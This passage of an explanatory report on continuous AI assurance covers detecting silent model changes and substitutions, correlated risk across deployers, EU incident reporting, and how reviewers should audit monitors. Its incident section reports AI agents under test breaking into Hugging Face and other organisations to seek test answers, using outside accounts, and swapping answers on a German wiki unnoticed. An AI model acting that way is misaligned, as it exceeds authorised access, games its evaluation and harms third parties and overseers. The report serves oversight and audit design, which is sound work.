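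distance = average similarity within batch A + average similarity within batch B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

Suppose two answers from the same batch match in 30 positions on average, but answers from different batches match in only 24. The distance is 30 + 30 − (2 × 24) = 12. If both batches came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero. To find out whether 12 is unusually large, software can shuffle the answers between the batches a thousand times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a distance of 12 or more, the batches probably differ.

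In simulations with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It was much weaker against the mildest form of quantization. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them differed from the files that Meta published. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of its services passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and state that the company did not know about the study in advance.

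Cai and colleagues got weaker results from the same test. On smaller models, it detected quantization less than 20% of the time. On larger models, it did no better than chance when the provider sent only a fifth of requests to the quantized copy.

### Tracking token probabilities

Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could produce. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token back and record these numbers. The numbers fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, so the method averages them over several requests:

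S = average over all tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability now|

Shuffling again shows whether S is larger than chance would explain.

The researchers made 290 altered copies of five small models, for example by training them a little more or deleting some of their weights, and compared three methods. The last column is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.50:

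| Method | Cost of one check | Hourly checks for a year | Chance of ranking correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 3.8 cents | $332 | 0.88 |
| Comparing batches of answers | 1.7 cents | $146 | 0.67 |
| Token probabilities | 0.002 cents | $0.14 | 0.92 |

The uncertainty ranges of the first and last methods overlap, so the clear advantage of token probabilities is their lower price. The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold the user sets for raising an alarm, so it can't be read from the ranking figure.

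Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months. They counted a change only when S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of them said it made changes regularly.

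Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the services they could reach returned token probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the text of its answers. When the randomness setting, or *temperature*, is at its minimum, a model normally gives the same first token every time it receives the same prompt. For a few prompts, though, two tokens are almost exactly tied and either may appear, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

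To find such prompts, software sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. It samples five of these 50 times each for a baseline, then three times each at every later check. If two answers to a prompt are still equally likely, three samples will all match 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the time, so relying on one prompt would cause too many false alarms. If the prompts behave independently, this will happen by chance on all five only about 0.1% of the time.

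Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at the prices in the table, with a 0.90 chance of ranking correctly on a similar set of altered models. The researchers also checked 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

### Checking that the seller supplies the right model

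A company that resells access to a model can save money by secretly supplying a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers.

A customer who can also buy from the official source can compare the supplier's model with the official one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses obscure factual questions that the official model answers consistently, even if wrongly. A different model is unlikely to make all the same mistakes. The method detected all 155 substitutions in its main test. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models, but with so few checks the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. A check of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 once the questions were ready. In the field, the method flagged 7 of 28 services.

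Cheaper tests ask for things such as a random number between 1 and 100, because each model favours different answers. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, tested 165 models this way. With the threshold set so that false alarms and missed substitutions were equally common, both rates were 7.3%. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five such questions and 250 requests, and each audit costs 0.3 to 4.8 cents. They report high detection rates across 240 pairs of models, but some models also failed the test when only their settings had changed.

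Buyers should ask whether a method's designers tested it on models they had not used to develop it. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a fingerprint for recognising related models. It was perfect in development, but on new models it could assess only half of the pairs, and among those it recognised only half of the related ones.

### A procedure for the bank

The software firm can run the cheap tests on the model, while the bank tests the whole assistant. The bank's test could use 100 saved complaints and check whether the assistant still sorts each one into the same category:

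1. **Fix the settings.** The firm records the model's version name, the host, the temperature, the instructions and the maximum length of an answer. It keeps them the same for every test, since a change in any of them can look like a new model.
2. **Record a baseline.** The bank saves the 100 categories on a day when the assistant also passes its full test. Otherwise it may spend months confirming that a faulty assistant hasn't changed.
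3. **Measure ordinary variation.** The bank reruns the complaints at different hours over the next two weeks, while the firm confirms that it has changed nothing. The bank counts how often a category differs from the baseline.
4. **Set an alarm level.** Fang and colleagues' calculation takes a cautious upper bound on ordinary variation and raises an alarm if a new result would be unlikely even at that bound.
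5. **Confirm with the real task.** After an alarm, the bank repeats the test the same day. If the difference persists, it runs the full test of several hundred complaints and checks the results against its limits for fraud complaints, leaks and appeal rights.
6. **Ask the supplier.** The bank sends the firm the dates and the differing answers, and the firm asks the provider whether the model, its numerical precision, its filters or its servers changed at that time.

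Rerunning the complaints more times in the third step makes the test better at detecting a change. Suppose the bank reruns them once and 8 of the 100 categories differ. The 99% upper bound on ordinary variation is then about 17%, and the alarm level is 24 differences. If the bank reruns them ten times and finds 80 differences in 1,000, the bound falls to about 10% and the alarm level to 16. If an update then changed the true rate to 20%, a test with an alarm level of 24 would detect it 19% of the time, and a test with a level of 16 would detect it 87% of the time. Both levels keep the chance of a false alarm in one test below 5%, but a weekly test needs a higher level because false alarms accumulate.

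If the cheap test's result changes but the full test's does not, the bank can keep using the assistant while it waits for an explanation. If the full test's score falls below a limit, the bank should act at once, even if the cheap test found nothing and the supplier insists that nothing has changed.

### Why the results can mislead

A detected change may be harmless. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two services was only moderately linked to the difference in their accuracy on a programming task. The 2025 study of token probabilities detected one change in which the text of the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converted tokens to text.

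Test prompts can also miss a harmful change. A test that checks only the first token will miss a change that makes letters end before they mention the right to appeal. A new filter that blocks some complaints about fraud will not affect the model's answer to the prompt "x".

Answers can also vary when the supplier has not changed the model. Servers process several customers' requests in one batch, and the other requests in the batch can slightly alter the calculations, as can a different chip or software version. Cai and colleagues set the temperature to its minimum and still never got exactly the same outputs from commercial services as from their own copies of the models. A check that required identical text would therefore raise false alarms constantly.

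A dishonest supplier could recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. It could easily spot a lone "x" sent every hour, but would find a realistic complaint among thousands harder to spot, especially since the bank regularly replaces its old test complaints. Using a substitute for only some requests is harder to detect, although in simulations Fang and colleagues caught 95% of cases in which 15% of requests went to a substitute.

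The firm should also check that it is allowed to run the tests. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that six of nine model providers had terms that either banned benchmarking or restricted competing uses in ways that could cover it.

### When a pinned version is enough

Many providers let customers *pin* a version by requesting it under a name that should always refer to the same model. Other names are *aliases*, which the provider can point to a newer model. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" referred to ten documented releases over 19 months. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented names that customers could pin. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model behind a name was the one in the provider's published safety tests.

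Pinning a model version may also fix less than a customer expects. The provider can keep the model's weights fixed and still change the filters, the hidden instructions or how it distributes requests among servers. A host can add its own filter, as Microsoft's Azure service does by default to OpenAI's models. Faults can also alter the answers. In 2025, errors in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

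The firm doesn't need to test a model's identity from outside if it runs the model on its own computers, has recorded the model file's fingerprint and controls every software update. Hardware attestation can also replace that test when the model runs on someone else's computers, if it covers the filters and instructions as well as the model. The bank would still need its full test in either case, because customers' complaints change even when the model does not.

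A pinned version bought directly from its developer is an intermediate case. The 2025 study found no changes in 19 OpenAI services over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, but this is still compatible with about two changes every five years in each service. A monthly check is probably enough for such a version, while an alias, a reseller or a host that does not disclose quantization justifies a daily one.

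Pins also expire when the provider retires the model, and the date can depend on the host. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon listed it until September. The firm should note the date for the host it uses and record a baseline for the replacement before that date.

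## Detecting risks that no single organisation can see

By testing its assistant from outside, the bank can learn a lot about that one assistant. It cannot learn that ninety other banks are sending letters with the same mistake. Several kinds of risk can remain even when every company's own checks pass:

| Risk | Example | Why nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| One model fails in many places at once | An update makes every product built on a model worse at recognising fraud | Each bank thinks it has a local fault |
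| Small harms spread over many deployers | Each of 100 banks leaves the right to appeal out of five more letters a month | Five letters are within each bank's normal variation |
| A fault where two systems meet | The assistant marks the most urgent complaints "1", and the bank's queueing software treats "1" as the least urgent | Each system passes its own tests |
| One organisation's agent acts on another's systems | An agent under test breaks into an outside company | The company sees an unknown intruder, and the tester sees a test |

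### A hundred firms on one model

Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance a year of a serious AI failure that costs $1 million. Their expected total loss is 100 × 1% × $1 million = $1 million a year, whether they all use one model or each uses a model that fails independently of the others. But the losses arrive very differently. If every failure starts in a model and hits all of that model's users, the figures are:

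| Models in use | Chance of a year with no failure | Chance that at least 20 firms fail in one year | Chance of ten years with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent models | 37% | Practically zero | 0.004% |
| 5 independent models, 20 firms on each | 95% | 4.9% | 61% |
| 1 model | 99% | 1% (all 100 firms) | 90% |

An insurer that covered all 100 firms and held $5 million in reserve would run short about once in 1,900 years if the firms' models failed independently. If the firms shared one model, the insurer would run short about once a century, by $95 million. Customers would be worse off too, because they could not escape the fault by switching firms.

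The last column matters for assurance. Ten quiet years would be strong evidence that the risk is below 1% if the firms used independent models. But if they all share one model, ten quiet years are the most likely outcome even when the risk is exactly 1%, so a clean record across 100 firms provides little more evidence than a clean record at one.

Sharing a model also has advantages. A popular model may be better than the alternatives, and its provider can repair a fault for everyone at once. If the shared model's risk were 0.2% a year, the expected loss would fall to $200,000, though there would still be a 1-in-500 chance of losing $100 million.

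Real firms are somewhere between the extremes, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying from a second provider therefore gives a bank less protection than the table shows for independent models.

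Connor Toups and colleagues studied 11 datasets of text, images and speech in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), and found that some people were misjudged by every available model. Improvements in individual models rarely reduced the number of such cases. Each service's average accuracy would not reveal these shared failures.

### How two companies learned what their agents had done

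In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents being tested had broken into other organisations' systems. The agents' owners and the victims each held part of the evidence, and they took weeks or months to piece it together.

*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet from a test environment. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. In July, the agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test.

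Hugging Face detected the intruder and shut it out. On July 16 it published a notice and said that it had gone to law enforcement, still without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's technical report describes the next four days:

- **July 17:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.
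- **July 19:** OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about its own research systems. Nobody connected it with Hugging Face.
- **July 20:** OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face confirmed that its intruder had taken the same credentials.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident publicly on July 21 and later added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. Neither company could have identified the intruder from its own records. Hugging Face knew what had happened on its systems but not who was responsible. OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave without knowing which systems they had accessed.

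OpenAI's disclosure of a different incident prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic notified the organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. The earliest incident had therefore gone undetected for about three months.

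The Anthropic incidents also began with a fault between two organisations. Anthropic told its models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the test environment of its partner, Irregular, did. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Cai's Reuters article of August 4, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*, reports that OpenAI then disclosed that a misconfiguration at Irregular had let OpenAI's agents onto the internet as well. One supplier's environment had therefore exposed two leading AI companies to the same fault.

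Cai also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of its own test. An agent built on an Anthropic model took 17 of them, and one built on an OpenAI model took two. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and it found no real-world harm.

Two outside researchers found another case by searching the web, according to Stan's *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (2026). OpenAI's agents had left about 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit, where they swapped answers to test questions, according to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (2026) reports that OpenAI had known about the activity and stayed quiet for weeks.

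### What the European Commission did

According to Foo (2026) of Reuters, officials said on July 31 that both companies had told the European Commission about the July incidents before telling the public. Two days later, the Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. MLex reports that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the Act. In September, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the German site.

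OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews account described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

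By early December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission might open one in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly.

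In July the Commission relied on the companies to report their own incidents. A company cannot report an incident it has missed, and Anthropic knew of none to report until July 23.

### Reporting incidents to authorities

The AI Act contains two reporting duties. The first is for providers of high-risk systems, which must notify the authority in the country where a serious incident happened. They must report as soon as they establish that their system caused it, or probably did, and within these limits after they become aware of it:

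| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider reporting a serious incident under Article 73 of the EU AI Act may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this reporting duty as an early warning system that lets authorities spot "potentially harmful patterns", which is a different purpose from a single provider's post-market monitoring. The duty covers high-risk systems, but the rule that determines which systems are high-risk will not apply before December 2027, so the duty is of little practical use yet.

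The second duty requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The EU's voluntary code of practice gives these providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not cover future ones. An incident involving only an unreleased model would be a harder case. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face incident came from an internal research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was also involved.

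As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's requirement took effect in January 2026 and generally sets a 15-day limit for reports.

Combining reports from different countries is useful only if they record the same things. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The European Commission says it wants its own reporting to align with this framework.

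Even counting incidents is difficult. The OECD's monitor, which gathers AI incidents from the news, has at least two entries that appear to describe the same Anthropic incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, groups 12 reports of the Hugging Face case into one incident. A rising number of entries may therefore reflect more news coverage rather than more failures.

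A legal threshold of "serious" also excludes the small harms in the first table. If 100 banks each leave the right to appeal out of five extra letters a month, probably none of them will have an incident to report, even though the omissions affect 500 customers a month.

### What aviation and medicine learned about reports

Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA. NASA runs the system so that people do not have to admit mistakes to the regulator that can punish them, and it removes names before sharing a report. It has collected well over a million reports and uses them to warn about confusing procedures and faulty equipment. NASA cautions that the number of reports does not show how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary.

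Doctors report suspected side effects of medicines in a similar way, and most cases never reach a regulator. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in *Under-reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) and found that, in the median study, 94% of cases went unreported. Different reporting rates can reverse a comparison between two AI models. Suppose model A causes 100 failures and its customers report 30% of them, while model B causes 300 and its customers report 5%. Model A looks twice as bad because it has 30 reports and model B has 15.

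Reports also lack a denominator, the number of times people used the product. Fifty reports about a model that answered 500 million requests amount to one per 10 million requests. Ten reports about a model that answered 20 million amount to one per 2 million, five times the rate. Model providers know how many requests their models answer, so an authority could require that number with each report.

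Drug regulators partly work around this problem by comparing shares of reports. Suppose 40 of 400 reports about one model (10%) concern missing appeal rights, compared with 80 of 4,000 reports about all other models (2%). The ratio is 5. Regulators commonly treat a ratio of 2 or more as a reason to look further if there are at least three cases. But the method works badly for a failure common to all the models, because it would make up a similar share of each model's reports and the ratio would stay near 1.

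### Registers of critical suppliers

A supervisor can identify where a shared failure might happen before it occurs. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, including the subcontractors behind important services. Supervisors collect these registers every year. Each bank's register lists only that bank's suppliers, but a supervisor with every bank's register can see, for example, that sixty banks depend on the same company.

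In November 2025, European supervisors used the registers to name the first 19 critical suppliers. The list included Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, but no company that mainly develops AI models. Supervisors can inspect the companies on the list, demand information and recommend changes.

A register records contracts well but gives little information about the AI models behind them. If three software firms rent the same model through three cloud companies, their customers may appear to have independent suppliers. A supervisor could fix this fairly easily by also asking for the model's name and version. A register updated yearly would still miss most model updates, and although it would show where a failure could spread, it would not show whether one had begun.

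### Adding up results without revealing them

Somebody has to combine figures from many deployers to detect small harms. Suppose each of 100 banks sends 10,000 letters a month, and about 30 of each bank's letters normally leave out the right to appeal. An update to the shared model raises this to 35. No bank would notice, because chance alone moves its monthly count by about 5.5 (one standard deviation). Across all the banks, the total rises from 3,000 to 3,500. Chance moves that total by only about 55, so the increase is about nine standard deviations and would be clear in the combined figures.

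Banks may not want competitors to see their error counts. With *secure aggregation*, they can calculate the total without showing anyone the individual figures. Each pair of banks secretly agrees on a random number, which one bank adds to its count and the other subtracts:

| Bank | True count | Random numbers | What the bank sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | +500, +200 | 735 |
| B | 28 | −500, +900 | 428 |
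| C | 42 | −200, −900 | −1,058 |
| **Total** | **105** | **0** | **105** |

The random numbers cancel out, so whoever adds up the messages learns only that the total is 105. Real systems use much larger numbers and still work if a bank drops out halfway. The method can't detect a bank that submits a false count. If A and B share their counts, they can also subtract them from the total to work out C's, so the method protects banks better in large groups.

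In 2016 a group of Boston employers used a related technique to measure the pay gap between men and women across more than 100,000 employees, without revealing any employer's payroll. American drug regulators use a simpler approach, in which health insurers keep their records, run the same program on them and return summaries. In 2014 Katherine Yih and colleagues used records from three insurers to study a vaccine against rotavirus, a stomach infection. They found about 1.5 extra cases of a rare bowel obstruction for every 100,000 first doses. The study covered roughly half a million first doses, so that is about eight extra cases, which a single insurer would have struggled to distinguish from chance.

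Both projects counted things that already had a shared definition. Banks would first have to agree on what counts as a missing right to appeal and on a common date for each model update.

### Sharing groups and the objections to them

Companies can also warn each other directly. Banks have exchanged warnings about cyberattacks through FS-ISAC since 1999. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can't easily judge what the forum has prevented, because its exchanges are confidential. But Anthropic says its own review followed OpenAI's public disclosure, which suggests that private channels had not prompted a review before then.

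*Liability* is one reason companies may not report incidents, since a report might help someone sue them. The Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not stop a claimant from using the facts. The American aviation regulator goes further and waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days and has a clean record for the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI companies would encourage reports, but it would need the same exclusions so that careless companies could not use it to avoid penalties.

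Confidentiality is a stronger objection. A detailed account can help attackers and harm the victims. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations that its models had entered. Fortune (2026) reported that three days after OpenAI's disclosure, AI executives were demanding more detail and OpenAI would not say when it would provide it. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. Companies can reduce this conflict by sharing information in stages. Hugging Face most needed to know whose agents had been on its servers. The two companies privately compared stolen credentials to begin working that out on July 20, five weeks before the technical report. OpenAI now also keeps a public page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, with updates by month.

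Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

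Much of this dispute concerns agreements to slow down, which are legally far riskier than exchanging facts about failures. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law, because such information is technical and reveals little to rivals about prices or plans. The same reasoning supports telling a competitor that a test supplier's machines are connected to the internet, but not jointly promising to delay a product.

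The bank can stay well within that limit by sending a shared pool a monthly report of the model's version, the date of the last update, the number of faulty letters and the total number of letters. It should report in months without faults too, because the fault rate can't be calculated correctly without those months' totals.

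## Judging whether a continuous programme can be trusted

The figures a bank sends to a shared pool, or to its own board, are only as reliable as the programme that produces them. Suppose the software firm shows the bank's board a dashboard that marks the complaints assistant "conformant" with every requirement. The board members have an hour and can't read code, so they need to find out who checked the dashboard, how, and who paid for the check.

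### The argument that monitors need independent review

Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, argues that no amount of monitoring removes the need for an occasional independent review. The argument has five steps:

1. A monitor is software, and its result, such as "conformant", is a claim about other software.
2. Nobody can establish that a system is reliable by checking it against itself, or against another system that nobody has verified.
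3. Adding another monitor to watch the original one only raises the same question about the new monitor.
4. Somebody independent of both the AI system and its monitor must therefore examine how the monitor has performed, and judge whether its metrics and limits make sense.
5. That examination happens on a particular date, so continuous assurance always rests on some point-in-time work.

Brown calls this the *bootstrapping problem*. Without the review, monitoring is "a confident report writer with no warrant". The review can be less frequent than audits of the AI, because the monitoring changes less often than the AI does. ETSI's specification supports Brown here, since it requires people to approve the measurement method before the software starts.

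Brown founded and runs BABL AI, which sells independent AI audits. This commercial interest in the conclusion is a reason to test each step of the argument.

It is hard to deny that a monitor's result is a claim, but the statement about unverified systems is too strong. Two unverified monitors can together provide an estimate of what both missed. Suppose two leak scanners of different designs check the same letters. Scanner A finds 60 leaks, scanner B finds 50, and 30 leaks are on both lists. If the scanners' mistakes are independent, B's list is a fair sample of all the leaks. A found 30 of those 50, or 60%, so there are about 60 / 0.6 = 100 leaks, and about 20 of them are on neither list. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way.

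The estimate is too low if the scanners share a weakness. If both overlook phone numbers written out in words, their lists might have 40 leaks in common. The same calculation then gives 75 leaks in total, with only five on neither list, when there could still be 100 leaks, with 30 on neither list. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using two AI scanners will probably overstate the share of leaks each one catches.

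Planted faults avoid this problem, because whoever plants a leak already knows the right answer. Software can plant new ones every day, so the evidence about a monitor doesn't have to be months old. This weakens Brown's last step, since much of the review can be continuous. But somebody still has to decide which faults to plant, and a program that plants only familiar kinds won't show whether the monitor catches others.

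Real-world outcomes don't depend on the monitor either. If customers reported 12 leaks last year and the scanner had flagged only seven of them, it is probably missing many leaks. But customers notice few leaks, so a year without reports is weak evidence that the scanner works.

Brown's argument is also too broad, because it applies to human auditors as well. If an unverified system can't establish that another is reliable, neither can an auditor whose competence nobody has verified, and somebody would have to audit the auditor. The chain of checks ends when a person looks at something that doesn't depend on any monitor, such as a letter containing a stranger's phone number. A good auditor knows which letters to look at and is free to report what they contain.

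These tests can't show whether the firm is measuring the right things. A scanner could catch every planted phone number when the contract was mainly about medical details. Brown is right that a person has to compare the metrics with the requirement, and that it shouldn't be the person who chose the metrics. But the bank doesn't necessarily have to hire an outside company. It is already independent of the software firm, so its own employees could do the review if they have the skills. Brown says such a review can take weeks, but gives no worked example or price.

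### Six checks for a reviewer

A reviewer with a few days and access to the software firm's records could make these checks:

| Check | What the reviewer does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Trace one requirement | Follows it from the contract to the metric and the limit | The contract allows no leaks, and nobody can explain the 0.5% limit |
| Recompute a sample | Picks 100 letters from the raw records and works out the results without the firm's software | The firm wants to pick the letters |
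| Plant known faults | Submits complaints with leaks or fraud in them and counts how many the monitors catch | The firm asks to see the test complaints first |
| Look for missing data | Compares the number of letters sent with the number checked | The numbers differ and nobody had noticed |
| See who can change the limits | Reads the history of changes to limits, exclusions and scanner settings | A manager whose bonus depends on the status can change them alone |
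| Follow one alarm | Picks an old alarm at random and follows it to the repair | Somebody closed it within a minute and wrote "no action" |

Missing data can turn a fail into a pass without anybody lying. Suppose the bank sent 10,000 letters last month, but the scanner checked only 9,400 because it can't read large-print letters. It found leaks in 28 of them, a rate of 0.3% against a limit of 0.5%. If 4% of the other 600 letters also contained a leak, that adds 24, so the true rate is 52 in 10,000, or 0.52%, and the assistant fails.

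Settings other than the official limit can also affect whether a metric passes. Many scanners give each possible leak a confidence score and flag only those that score above a cut-off. An engineer who raises the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 to reduce false alarms also lowers the measured leak rate, while the limit on the dashboard stays at 0.5%. The reviewer should therefore ask for the history of every setting that can change the result. If a setting changed just before a failing metric began to pass, the reviewer should recalculate that month's figure with the old setting.

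A board won't do any of this itself, but it can ask who did it, when, and what they found. If it has time for only one question, the best is probably how many planted faults the monitors missed last quarter, because even an answer of "none" requires someone to have planted some.

### What 18 out of 20 proves

Suppose the reviewer plants 20 leaks and the scanner catches 18. The measured detection rate is 90%, but the true rate could be much lower. A scanner that catches 80% of leaks would catch at least 18 of the 20 about 21% of the time, and one that catches 75% would do so about 9% of the time. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the true rate is 72%.

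A board that wants to know whether the scanner catches at least 90% of leaks needs a larger test:

| Leaks planted | Caught | Measured rate | Lower bound | Shows at least 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 90% | 72% | No |
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 86% | No |
| 29 | 29 | 100% | 90% | Barely |
| 61 | 59 | 97% | 90% | Barely |
| 200 | 188 | 94% | 90% | Barely |

Even a perfect score on 20 leaks isn't enough. Good scanners are also more likely to fail the smaller tests. A scanner that really catches 95% of leaks has only a 41% chance of missing two or fewer out of 61, but an 80% chance of missing 12 or fewer out of 200. The firm and the bank should agree on the number of leaks before the test, so that the firm can't keep adding cases until it passes.

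These figures are reliable only if the planted leaks resemble the real ones. Suppose the scanner caught all 15 of the leaks planted in tidy text but only three of the five planted in messy text. If half of all real leaks occur in messy text, the best estimate of the overall detection rate is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%. This estimate is very uncertain, because catching three out of five is compatible with a true rate for messy text anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so the reviewer should plant more leaks in messy text.

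The reviewer should write the test complaints and keep them secret, since people and AI models can behave differently when they recognise a test. The complaints should use invented customers and carry a hidden marker that stops the letters before they leave the bank. The reviewer should also track what happens after each alarm. If the scanner raises alarms for 18 of the 20 leaks but employees act on only 15, the programme has stopped 75% of the leaks.

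### How programmes go wrong

A firm can meet a metric without achieving what the metric was meant to ensure. If the bank requires 98% of fraud complaints to reach a human, the assistant can score 100% by sending every complaint to the fraud team. Fraud victims then wait behind customers complaining about fees. The usual remedy is to add a second metric that this trick makes worse, such as the share of the fraud team's cases that have nothing to do with fraud. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics instead of only validating the ones the company preselected, and to protect the criteria against gaming.

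People also ignore alarms, often understandably. If the bank's ten weekly tests raise 26 false alarms and two real ones a year, an employee who closes every alarm unread will be right 26 times out of 28. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's monitor worked, but the on-call staff let the test continue. A reviewer should therefore check that each alarm has a named owner, a deadline and a written reason for the decision, and that somebody has the authority to stop the system at any hour.

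The party being assessed often selects the evidence. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower, deepdelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that Delve, a startup that sells software for automating compliance work, produced fake evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved them without proper checks. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the allegations concern SOC 2 reports and certificates to ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, and could affect hundreds of companies. Delve denied the allegations, saying that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

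The allegations come from one anonymous source and may be wrong. But even on Delve's account, the assurance depended entirely on whether the auditors checked what the templates said, which a customer can't tell from a finished report. A reviewer who picks 100 letters from the raw records doesn't have to work out who filled in the forms.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

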